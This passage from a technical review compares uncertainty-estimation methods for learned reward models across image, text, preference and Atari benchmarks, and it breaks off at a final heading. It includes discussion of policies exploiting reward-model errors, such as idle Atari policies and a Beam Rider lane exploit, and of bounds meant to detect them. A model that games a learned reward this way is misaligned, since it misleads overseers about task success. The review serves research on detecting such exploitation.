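Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photos, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortion increased, and on Criteo it left the network worse calibrated than it was without correction. Temperature scaling fits a single constant on familiar data, so it cannot adapt to inputs on which the network makes more errors.

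On distorted CIFAR-10 photos, the last-layer methods typically did slightly worse than the single network. They account for uncertainty only in the last layer's weights, which helps little if a blurred cat produces the features of a clear dog. Using a Gaussian process as the last layer did not beat the other last-layer methods on CIFAR-10, and larger Gaussian processes were hard to train on Criteo and ImageNet.

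The ranking also depended on the dataset and the measure. Variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, but the team could not get it to work well on Criteo. On Criteo, dropout had the lowest ECE and the ensemble ranked in the middle, but the ensemble had the best Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) over most of the range of shifts. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also measures how well a model distinguishes clicks from non-clicks.

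In a test on DNA sequences, the models classified a mix of bacteria from the ten training classes and from 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

### Natural shifts and a failure on text

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six datasets from WILDS, a collection with naturally occurring shifts, which blurring a photo imitates only crudely. These shifts include wildlife cameras at new locations, satellite images from other years and product reviews by new reviewers. The team compared several forms of variational inference, a last-layer Laplace approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Gaussian process and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. They also built an ensemble of models for each method except the Gaussian process.

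The team also reported ECE without the absolute value, which is negative for overconfident models and positive for underconfident ones. By this measure, ensembles mainly lowered confidence. This helped where single models were overconfident, but it tended to make well-calibrated models underconfident. Averaging lowers confidence because it pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle. If five members give a class 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55, the average is 0.78. That may be too low if the five together are right more often than any one of them.

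On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single models by a wide margin. An ensemble of Bayesian approximations did only slightly better than an ensemble of ordinary networks. The Laplace approximation was the best-calibrated single model on wildlife photos, but it was overconfident and less accurate on satellite and cell images.

One of the six tasks was to predict a number, a region's wealth index, which makes it the closest to training a reward model on absolute scores. On this task, single models trained by variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight were among the best calibrated, but an ensemble of them was the worst calibrated of the ensembles. A method's calibration as a single model was therefore a poor predictor of its calibration in an ensemble.

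The pattern did not hold on the two text tasks, for which the team fine-tuned DistilBERT, a tiny language model by current standards, to detect toxic comments and to predict star ratings. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Variational inference on the last layer was the most accurate method, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was much more overconfident on the star ratings. SWAG had the best calibration.

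Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because all members started from the same pretrained weights and ended near the same solution. But the members of their image ensembles also shared pretrained weights, and those ensembles worked, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The number of training updates was also similar, at 84,000 for toxic comments and 97,000 for wildlife photos. They acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

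### Bayesian adapters in 2026

More recent tests apply Bayesian methods to LoRA adapters, usually on multiple-choice questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on other science questions and on four more distant subjects: computer science, engineering, law and health. With Monte Carlo dropout, ECE rose from 0.09 on the original test set to between 0.34 and 0.39 on the distant subjects. With the paper's own probabilistic adapter, it rose from 0.06 to between 0.11 and 0.20.

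Calibration improved largely because confidence fell, and the answers changed little. On the law questions, both methods got 37.9% right, but the expected calibration error was 0.34 with dropout and 0.17 with the probabilistic adapter. A reward model that improved only in this way would still score the wrong response higher about as often as before.

Results on Llama 3.1 8B, published seven years after Ovadia and colleagues' study, also show that strong shift damages the calibration of Bayesian methods. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), a Bayesian adapter method, C-LoRA, had an ECE of 0.07 on the test set that matched its training data. Its ECE stayed at 0.06 to 0.07 on related science questions but reached 0.26 on chemistry and 0.30 on physics.

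Both papers introduce a method and compare it with baselines their authors ran, which tends to favor the new method. Shared code reduces this problem. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes nine baselines, including dropout and a Laplace approximation, from one library, the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, and averages each over ten samples.

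### Reward models fine-tuned from one language model

Gleave and Irving found that their ensembles were well calibrated but that the ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to their error. They built each ensemble by copying a single pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuning all of its weights on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each member, they gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, so each member learned from a random half of the data. The models had 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest ensembles had 42 members.

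Another test of the reward models used 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from the reward training. Calibration held up, but the shift from the training data was mild. The largest model agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 65.9% on news. Policies trained against a learned reward can produce high-scoring gibberish, which is much further from the labeled data than a news summary.

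Human labels are enough to measure a model's calibration, but not its error on a single pair. If 60% of people prefer summary A and the model gives A a probability of 0.6, the model is exactly right, but four in ten labels will still count as errors. Gleave and Irving therefore used an oracle, the model trained on all the human comparisons, both to label the ensembles' training pairs and to supply the true probabilities. They measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the oracle's and the ensemble's probabilities, and the uncertainty as the variance of the members' probabilities.

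The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, and the highest value came from the news summaries. Some of this rise is expected, because a variance estimated from only three members is very noisy. Giving each member a random half of the data instead of all of it made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving concluded that the uncertainty estimates were poor. The correlation alone does not prove this, because even perfect estimates would not give a correlation of 1. An uncertainty estimate gives the typical size of an error, and any single error can be much larger or smaller. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the pairs and 2 for the other half, and the model's uncertainty estimates equal these values. A pair from the more uncertain half then has a larger error than a pair from the other half only 70% of the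 time, and the rank correlation is 0.35. With standard deviations of 1 and 10, the correlation would be 0.76.

A correlation of 0.36 could therefore mean that the estimates are bad or that the pairs differ little in how uncertain they are. A conservative score would help little in either case. It would lower the wrong rewards if the estimates are bad, and if the uncertainties are nearly equal, it would lower all rewards by about the same amount and hardly change their order.

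The oracle design also misses errors that the oracle and the ensemble share. If both overrate long summaries, the test records no error, but a policy could exploit the overrating.

Gleave and Irving also tested whether the ensemble's uncertainty helped choose which pairs to label. An algorithm repeatedly drew 16 random pairs and requested a label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels. One version chose the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most. Another picked a random member and followed its predictions. Both used the ensemble to separate epistemic uncertainty from label noise, but neither clearly beat random choice. The algorithm could choose only from existing pairs, so a method that wrote new, more informative pairs might do better.

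In 2017, a similar ensemble method reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks its developers tried. The contrast fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that fine-tuning every ensemble member from the same language model leaves them too alike, though the tasks also differ in many other ways. Eisenstein and colleagues later tested this suspicion with separately pretrained members.

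Shared pretraining does not always keep disagreements small. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten linear reward heads on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same preference data. The variance between their rewards averaged more than 4, and constant offsets did not account for all of it. Fully trained linear heads that use the same features agree in every direction that the labels constrain, so the remaining disagreement probably comes from incomplete training or from directions that the labels leave open. The average variance does not show whether the heads disagree most where their rewards are wrong.

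### Four methods in one framework

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods built specifically for reward models. It covers four:

- **Small heads:** an ensemble of 20 two-layer networks, with 128 units per layer, on one frozen embedding.
- **Adapters:** an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head.
- **Dropout:** 20 random masks before the last layer of a language model trained directly on preferences. The reward is a multiple of the log ratio between a response's probability under this model and under its starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
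- **Bayesian linear head:** one linear layer with a Laplace approximation.

The Bayesian linear head is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. *RewardUQ* includes no Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel and no variational method like Hong and colleagues'. It leaves out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning.

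The team started from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout needed more compute, so the team ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. It trained every method on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

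#### How the ranking score works

*RewardUQ* computes ECE from each method's mean rewards without using the uncertainty estimates, so ECE could not show which estimate was best. The team also rejected hyperparameter settings whose ECE on validation data exceeded 0.05, which explains some of the similarity between the methods' ECE values.

A second calibration measure does use the uncertainties. Each response gets an interval that extends a fixed multiple of the standard deviation on either side of its mean reward. The intervals for two responses give upper and lower bounds on the probability that people prefer one to the other. The measure averages how far the observed preference frequencies fall outside these bounds. Because it penalizes only frequencies outside the bounds, a method could score perfectly with intervals so wide that they exclude nothing.

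The ranking score does penalize uselessly wide intervals. It calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of pairs that the mean rewards put in the right and wrong order, and let CT and CF be the confident predictions among them. The score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

with α = 0.2. At α = 0 the score depends only on the proportions of right and wrong predictions that are confident. Higher values give more weight to accuracy. Here is the score for some imaginary models on 100 pairs:

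| Model | Right, and confident | Wrong, and confident | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confident | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Confident on a random half | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Always confident | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Confident mostly when right | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 0.58 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0.62 |

The last model's intervals never overlap, so they give no useful estimate of uncertainty, but the model still scores higher than a less accurate one whose uncertainty estimates are informative. A higher score can therefore come from more accurate rewards, better uncertainty estimates or both.

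The overlap rule also ignores correlations between rewards. In the earlier linear example, the model assigns a probability close to 1 that the episode at x = 10 has a higher reward than the one at x = 9. But even intervals of half a standard deviation on each side overlap, so the rule counts the comparison as unconfident. The rule can therefore understate a Bayesian linear head's confidence in the order of two responses.

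#### What it found

ECE on RewardBench was mostly below 0.10 for all four methods. The error of the bounds was mostly below 0.04, although it jumped for the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Smaller models gave more predictions close to 0.5, and their predictions further from 0.5 tended to be slightly overconfident.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on the 62,000-comparison dataset. Larger models brought diminishing returns. Confident correct predictions increased with model size, but confident errors declined more slowly.

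The results depended heavily on the starting model. The Bayesian linear head and the small heads, which leave the embedding unchanged, improved substantially when the embedding came from a model already trained on rewards. When it came from the general-purpose Qwen models, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, whose training can adjust the embedding. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so their comparisons may have understated how well low-compute methods on a frozen embedding can perform.

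Part of the gain came from accuracy, because the models that started from Skywork ordered more pairs correctly, which raises the ranking score by itself. They also had more confident correct predictions. Skywork's 26 million comparisons are about 420 times the size of the smallest dataset in the study, so the result is of little use for a task with few labels and no related reward model, such as the robot arm. A last-layer method also treats the embedding as certain, so its variance leaves out any uncertainty about the embedding that remains after those 26 million comparisons.

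### Intervals with a guarantee

Another way to set an interval's width is to check it against held-out labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single reward model to predict quantiles of a response's rating. The quantiles divide the possible ratings into bands of equal probability. For each held-out response, the method tries the narrowest single band, then the narrowest run of two adjacent bands, and so on until the run contains the actual rating, and it records the number of bands needed. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90% coverage, it takes the 900th smallest count and uses the narrowest run of that many bands as the interval for each new response.

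This procedure, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees that the intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, even if the reward model is bad, in which case the intervals are wide. The guarantee requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and policy training breaks this condition as soon as it changes the responses.

The interval's width also measures how much ratings vary for a given response, which is different from epistemic uncertainty. A familiar response on which people disagree should therefore get a wide interval. An unfamiliar response should get one too, but the training objective doesn't ensure this. Pan and colleagues argue that the interval widens where ratings are sparse, but their stronger guarantee, for individual responses, assumes that the model has already learned the correct quantiles for those responses.

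### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a math problem, and many users interpret its score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had six language models complete each partial solution eight times and used the share of correct answers as the true probability. Their main process reward model, with 7 billion parameters, was overconfident for all six. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, a set of problems similar to its training data, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on the harder AIME competition problems.

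The study compared ways to correct the scores afterwards, but no Bayesian methods or ensembles. Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections often helped for the weaker language models, for which nearly all scores were too high. They generally failed on the AIME problems, in line with the earlier findings on distorted photos. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the reward model to predict quantiles of the success probability from the problem and the steps so far. This reduced the ECE to at most 0.15 on MATH500 and 0.10 on AIME.

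The lowest ECE, 0.004, came from the weakest language model on AIME, which solved only 0.4% of the problems. A reward model that always predicted failure would have had about the same ECE.

Calibration helped decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 2 attempts for p = 0.9 and 13 for p = 0.3, so overconfident scores lead to far too few attempts. For the weakest language model on MATH500, choosing the best of 64 solutions gave 47.6% accuracy. With the original scores, the formula gave only about one attempt per problem, and accuracy fell to 22.8%. With the corrected scores, it gave 41 attempts on average, and accuracy was 46.2%.

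Park and colleagues point out that calibration is unnecessary for choosing the best of a fixed set of solutions. Any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. Temperature scaling preserves this order for a model with a single output, so it can improve ECE without changing which response best-of-n sampling selects.

### Rare errors in a test set

Fixed tests are good at exposing failures. A method whose probabilities are badly wrong on mildly shifted data is unlikely to do better on a trained policy's more unusual responses. If a method's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors on held-out pairs, there is little reason to subtract that uncertainty from the reward.

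Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because an average over held-out data gives little weight to rare errors. Suppose a reward model wrongly scores one response in 100 above every good response. These errors can add at most 0.01 to the ECE, which is less than the differences between many of the methods above. But a set of 100 random responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these overrated responses, and best-of-100 sampling will then choose one. With 500 responses, the chance is 99%.

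A harder test would use responses from a policy already optimized against the reward model. Those responses would need new labels, though, and any change to the reward model or its penalty would lead the policy to produce different responses.

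## Control tasks with few labeled trajectories

In simulated robotics and video games, researchers can judge a reward model by the behavior of the policy it trains. They hide the true reward, fit a reward model to a few labels, train a policy on that model, and score the policy with the true reward, which works even when the policy's behavior is far from the labeled data. The reward models are small, so one team can run several uncertainty methods on the same tasks. None of the studies below ran variational inference, and the main Gaussian process study did not include a neural network in its comparison.

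### Better calibration, similar policies

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (2026) tested five methods on 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of logged behavior for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the log alone. The tasks include making robots run (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), twirling a pen with a robot hand, and navigating mazes. The methods were an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation over all the weights, Markov chain sampling of the last layer's weights, and a new method based on the Kalman filter. Markov chain sampling draws weights from a long random walk that visits each region of possible weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

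Each label compares two 50-step segments of logged behavior. The team generated the labels from the true reward, and roughly 5 to 15% were wrong. Every method started with eight comparisons and then chose 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs, always taking the pair with the highest information gain. This gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the sampled models' predictions. For models split evenly between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, as in the earlier example of label noise, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If all the models give 0.5, the gain is 0.

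A Kalman filter keeps a Gaussian over the weights and updates it after each label without revisiting earlier ones. In the example with one feature and four scores, the filter would start from the prior precision of 1, add 10, 2.5, 2.5 and 10 as the scores arrive, and end at the exact posterior precision of 26. With comparisons, the filter is approximate because it replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line at the current estimate.

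As with the Laplace approximation, the size of the covariance matrix is a problem. The HalfCheetah reward network takes 17 numbers as input and has 5,377 weights, so a full matrix would have 29 million entries. Zhou and Bıyık first fitted the network to the eight starting comparisons and saved 200 versions of its weights along the way. They then ran the filter only in the 200 main directions in which those weights had varied, which reduced the matrix to 40,000 entries. This treats the weights as certain in every other direction.

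The Kalman filter fitted the preferences in held-out labels about as well as last-layer sampling and better than the other methods. Zhou and Bıyık measured the area under the curve of log-likelihood against the number of labels. The filter led last-layer sampling by 0.01, which could be chance, the ensemble by 0.05, the Laplace approximation by 0.21 and dropout by 0.25. The filter took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling, partly because the other methods refit to all earlier labels after each new one.

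The ensemble scored lower partly because it was small. In a further test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood rose from −0.52 with five networks to −0.31 with 100, while the filter's stayed between −0.22 and −0.29. Dropout's stayed between −0.61 and −0.82. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69.

Using each model to select comparisons, instead of selecting them at random, raised the area under the curve by 0.12 for the ensemble, 0.04 for Laplace and 0.03 for last-layer sampling. It brought no clear improvement for the filter or dropout. In Gleave and Irving's experiments with language models, it did not clearly help ensembles.

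The filter also had the lowest ECE, computed with ten bins, and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble with actively chosen labels. Zhou and Bıyık plot these results without giving numbers. The evidence is weaker than for reward fit because it comes from three seeds and the paper is inconsistent about which tasks it covers. The results come from a single Walker2d dataset according to a caption, but are pooled over all 12 tasks according to the appendix.

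The preferred segment always comes second in the test pairs, which also affects how to interpret the ECE. If predictions were binned by the probability assigned to the second segment, the observed frequency would be 1 in every bin, and the most confident model would have the lowest ECE. Binning by the model's confidence in its predicted winner avoids this problem. The team's calibration diagrams cover only half of the probability range, which suggests that the team binned by confidence.

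Despite these marked differences in reward fit, all five methods led to policies of similar quality on average over the 12 tasks, with five seeds each. Zhou and Bıyık scored every state in the log with each method's reward model, then trained policies with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that favors logged actions with better-than-expected results. The policies matched those trained on the true reward or fell slightly short of them. Zhou and Bıyık point out the contrast with reward fit and do not claim that their method trains better policies.

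Calibration could have little effect in this design. Zhou and Bıyık labeled the log with the average reward of the sampled models, without a penalty for uncertainty. A state on which the models disagreed widely therefore got the same reward as one on which they agreed, if the averages were equal. Their disagreement could influence the policy only through the choice of pairs to label.

They also normalized the rewards before training the policies, which removes errors of scale. Suppose one reward model is correct and another gives ten times its values. If two segments' total rewards differ by 0.5 under the correct model, that model predicts that the higher-reward segment will be preferred with probability 0.62. The other model predicts 0.99, which is badly overconfident, but after normalization both models train the same policy. Errors of scale may partly explain dropout's poor log-likelihood,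 since an overconfident model can score below −0.69 and still put most pairs in the right order.

Zhou and Bıyık also tested reward fit on three other kinds of data, without training policies:

- **Images:** On three tasks from V-D4RL, a version of D4RL with camera images, the filter and the ensemble fitted about equally well and dropout did worse. The team did not run Laplace or last-layer sampling there.
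- **Real robot arms:** On three tasks with logs from real arms, where each label marks a successful attempt as better than a failed one, the filter and last-layer sampling did best.
- **Human labels:** With crowd-sourced preferences on D4RL, no method fitted well, and choosing comparisons actively did not help any of them.

### Tasks on which the reward hardly matters

Similar policies could also mean that the tasks barely depend on the reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on 17 D4RL datasets by training policies with the true reward replaced by zero everywhere or by its average over the dataset. On most datasets, these policies were hardly worse than those trained on the true reward. The table gives the true returns of some of the policies, trained with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline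 algorithm.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
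| Hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

The loss is the gap between the true reward's score and the best score among the three alternatives, divided by the gap between the true reward's score and the worst. For Maze2D-medium it is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. If an alternative scores higher than the true reward, the loss is 0.

AWR trains the policy to imitate logged actions and gives each action the weight

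exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the average return from that state and β is a constant. With zero rewards every weight is 1, and the policy simply copies the log. If an expert produced the log, the copy is a good policy. A constant reward can even carry information. A fall ends a Hopper episode early, so a constant positive reward gives a higher return to runs in which the robot stays upright. On Hopper-medium, this was enough to train a better policy than the true reward did.

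Only five of the 17 datasets reached Shin and colleagues' cutoff, a loss of about 20%: two mazes, traffic merging, HalfCheetah-random and a kitchen task for a robot arm. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used a cutoff of 25%, which HalfCheetah-random would have missed on the 2023 figures.

Whether the reward affects the policy trained on a dataset also depends on the algorithm. On Maze2D-medium, AWR lost 86% of the achievable gain when trained with a trivial reward. BEAR, another offline algorithm, lost nothing because it failed to learn the task even with the true reward, returning 18.6 compared with 44.8 for a random policy.

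These results make Zhou and Bıyık's similar policies less surprising. Their 12 tasks include mazes, where the reward strongly affected results in the AWR tests, and running robots, where it mostly did not. Their offline algorithm was different, but it also reduces to copying the logged behavior when all rewards are zero. On most tasks, their zero-reward policies did worse than policies trained on the true reward. But an average over all 12 tasks includes some on which no reward model could have clearly outperformed the others.

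Shin and colleagues' test of ensemble size has the same problem. On Hopper-medium, with pairs chosen by disagreement, the final policies returned 1,025 with three reward models, 1,116 with seven and 1,100 with 14. Training with a constant reward gave a higher return, 1,193, so these results are weak evidence about the best ensemble size.

### Ensembles against dropout

For their main comparison, Shin and colleagues used an ensemble of seven networks and a dropout network run 30 times with different random masks on its last layer. As in Zhou and Bıyık's study, they used the uncertainty only to choose which pairs to label. They chose pairs either by information gain or by disagreement, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favor the first segment, and compared both methods with labeling random pairs. They used only 10 to 15 labels for the mazes and 200 for HalfCheetah-random, all taken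 from the true reward without errors.

Shin and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout with two ways of choosing pairs on each of the five responsive datasets. Choosing pairs with an ensemble led to better policies than choosing them at random in seven of the ten cases, while dropout did so in only one. Choosing by ensemble disagreement gave the best policy on three datasets. The paper says this method beat random choice on all five, but its table shows random choice ahead on traffic merging.

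Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. This scale can make a reward model look better than it is. On HalfCheetah-random, training with zero reward already scores 80, so the 84 that dropout reached with disagreement is barely an improvement.

The team also measured how often each reward model ranked held-out pairs correctly. The table lists this accuracy, then the trained policy's return, for the three datasets where both come from the same round of labeling.

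| Labeled pairs | Maze2D-umaze | Maze2D-medium | Traffic merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.818 / 78 | 0.686 / 72 | 0.841 / 110 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.817 / 94 | 0.783 / 86 | 0.881 / 89 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 0.770 / 89 | 0.824 / 71 | 0.861 / 92 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 0.874 / 88 | 0.795 / 53 | 0.884 / 86 |
| Dropout, information gain | 0.715 / 61 | 0.756 / 44 | 0.893 / 84 |

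On traffic merging, ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by the policies they trained, so the least accurate model trained the best policy. On Maze2D-medium, random pairs gave the lowest accuracy and the second-best policy. Each result uses three seeds, so some of this is certainly noise, and accuracy is not the same as calibration. Still, the most accurate reward model did not train the best policy on any of the three datasets.

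The policy algorithm also changed the ranking. Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its value estimates for actions that the log doesn't contain. On Maze2D-medium, the return fell from 53 to 2 for dropout with disagreement and rose from 71 to 115 for the ensemble with information gain. On the smaller maze, dropout with disagreement came first at 102, and the ensemble with disagreement came last at 55. They conclude that dropout works better with CQL and ensembles work better with AWR, but the drop for dropout on Maze2D-medium doesn't fit that conclusion. Konyushkova and colleagues had seen a similar dependence on the algorithm with their robot arm.

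In a small test with human labels, ensembles did modestly better than dropout. Six people compared segments from Maze2D-medium, and each reward model learned from 15 of one person's answers. The resulting policies returned about 117 on average with either ensemble version and 106 to 110 with dropout. Policies trained on randomly chosen pairs did slightly better, at 120, and the true reward gave 135. Each person had answered only 100 questions, so the methods had few pairs to choose from.

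### Atari games

Offline algorithms keep a policy close to the logged data. Online training can move it much further from the labeled trajectories, and in one set of Atari experiments the differences between methods were far larger. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained policies for 50 million frames on rewards learned from 12 recordings of mediocre play per game. They ranked the recordings by game score, which gives 66 comparisons per game, and hid the score from the reward model and the policy.

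Bayesian REX learns 64 features of the screen and then freezes them. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and Markov chain sampling draws 200,000 sets of weights from the posterior. Because the features are fixed, the computer sums them only once per recording, which lets a laptop draw 100,000 sets in about five minutes.

The baselines were an ensemble of five networks and a network with a dropout rate of 0.5. Both built on T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward network to ranked recordings. The table gives average scores over 30 games, including published results for a single T-REX network.

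| Game | Best recording | Single network | Ensemble | Dropout | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,925 | 7,243 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 254 | 53 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 282 | 112 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,165 | 388 | 1,119 | 961 |

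In the appendix table comparing Bayesian REX with the ensemble and dropout, the paper swaps the labels of the two Bayesian REX columns. The table here follows the main text, which agrees with the scores the paper gives elsewhere for the same policies.

When policies were trained on the mean reward, Bayesian REX scored higher than dropout in every game except Beam Rider and higher than the ensemble in three of the five games. On Enduro, the mean reward also did much better than the most probable reward, so averaging over the posterior can help even without a penalty for uncertainty. However, the single network beat every other method on Enduro and Seaquest.

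Beam Rider is an exception, but not a very secure one. Dropout's lead over the ensemble is about twice its standard error, calculated from the spread between games. The 30 games appear to come from one trained policy, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. Brown and colleagues don't explain the result.

The uncertainty method does not fully explain the other differences either, because Bayesian REX learned its features partly by predicting actions, future frames and the time between frames, and the dropout network did not. As in *RewardUQ*, the quality of the frozen features mattered a great deal. With features trained only on these extra tasks, without the ranked recordings, Bayesian REX scored at most 180 on Beam Rider and 0 on Enduro.

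Zhou and Bıyık's last-layer sampling uses the same approach as Bayesian REX. In their 2026 comparison, it again fitted preferences well, but the policies it trained offline were no better than those trained with the other methods.

### Bounds that detect an exploited reward

Researchers can also use a posterior over rewards to check a policy after training. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times and averaged each feature's total across the runs. They then computed the policy's expected return under each sampled set of weights and took the 5th percentile as a lower bound. They tried the method on four checkpoints of a policy trained on the real game score, from A (the weakest) to D (usually the strongest), and on a policy that never acts.

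The idle policy scores 0 in all five games, but in some it keeps the game running for about 100,000 steps, until the emulator stops. A reward model that gives a small positive reward for every step will overrate it. On Beam Rider, the idle policy's average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for checkpoint D. The lower bound ranked the two correctly, at −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for D.

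The length of the game explains much of this. The idle policy's predicted reward per step was only 0.001 on average and −0.016 at the lower bound. Every step depends on the same uncertain weights, so the uncertainty doesn't average out and becomes enormous over 100,000 steps.

Each cell in the next table gives the lower bound for the idle policy, then the bound for checkpoint D. The methods use different scales, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

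| Game | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557 / 32 | −5,644 / −304 | −3,386 / 11 |
| Breakout | 1 / 6 | −95,987 / −2,140 | 3,912 / 29 |
| Enduro | −32 / 193 | −3,876 / 270 | 850 / 422 |
| Seaquest | 843 / 25 | −28,210 / −837 | 10,479 / 214 |
| Space Invaders | 4 / 64 | −312 / 9 | −9 / 16 |

The ensemble ranked the idle policy below D in all five games, Bayesian REX in four, and dropout in two. But the ensemble also ranked D below A in three games, so relying on its bound would have meant rejecting real progress. Bayesian REX and dropout ranked D above A in every game. The comparison is not quite fair to the ensemble and dropout, because Brown and colleagues computed the percentiles for those two methods over individual episodes as well as over models, so the bounds include chance variation between episodes.

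In the three games where dropout favored the idle policy, the policies trained on dropout's reward scored 53, 112 and 0, which is consistent with training having exploited the reward for long games. That would not explain the ensemble's score of zero on Seaquest, where its bound correctly rejected the idle policy. The ensemble also predicted a higher average return for checkpoint A than for B, C or D, so its reward was wrong about ordinary play too.

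On Seaquest, Bayesian REX missed the exploit completely. When a posterior is confident but wrong, its lower bound is wrong too. On Breakout, it raised a false alarm about the policy trained on the most probable reward, which scored 401 points but had a bound of −370, far below the idle policy's. The best recording had scored only 32, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings left open the possibility that only the lower bricks were worth hitting. A low bound shows that a policy is unlike the labeled data, which can be true even when the policy is unusually good.

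A few more labels corrected both errors. On Breakout, the team added one recording of the trained policy, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. The trained policy's bound rose to 289 and the idle policy's fell to −14. On Seaquest, adding one recording of the idle policy lowered its bound from 843 to −578. The bound may therefore be most useful for choosing which behavior a person should rank next.

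A last test on Beam Rider compared three policies over 2,000 steps each:

| Policy | Game score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real score | 2,135 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 649 | 38.1 |
| Exploits a gap between the enemies' firing lanes | 2 | 10.2 |

The bound correctly ranked the exploit last, but it ranked the policy trained on the learned reward above one that scored three times as much. Training had probably exploited errors that raised both that policy's predicted return and its bound. A bound is therefore least reliable for the policy that most needs checking, unless the bound comes from labels or models that weren't used to train that policy.

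### Exact posteriors and Gaussian processes

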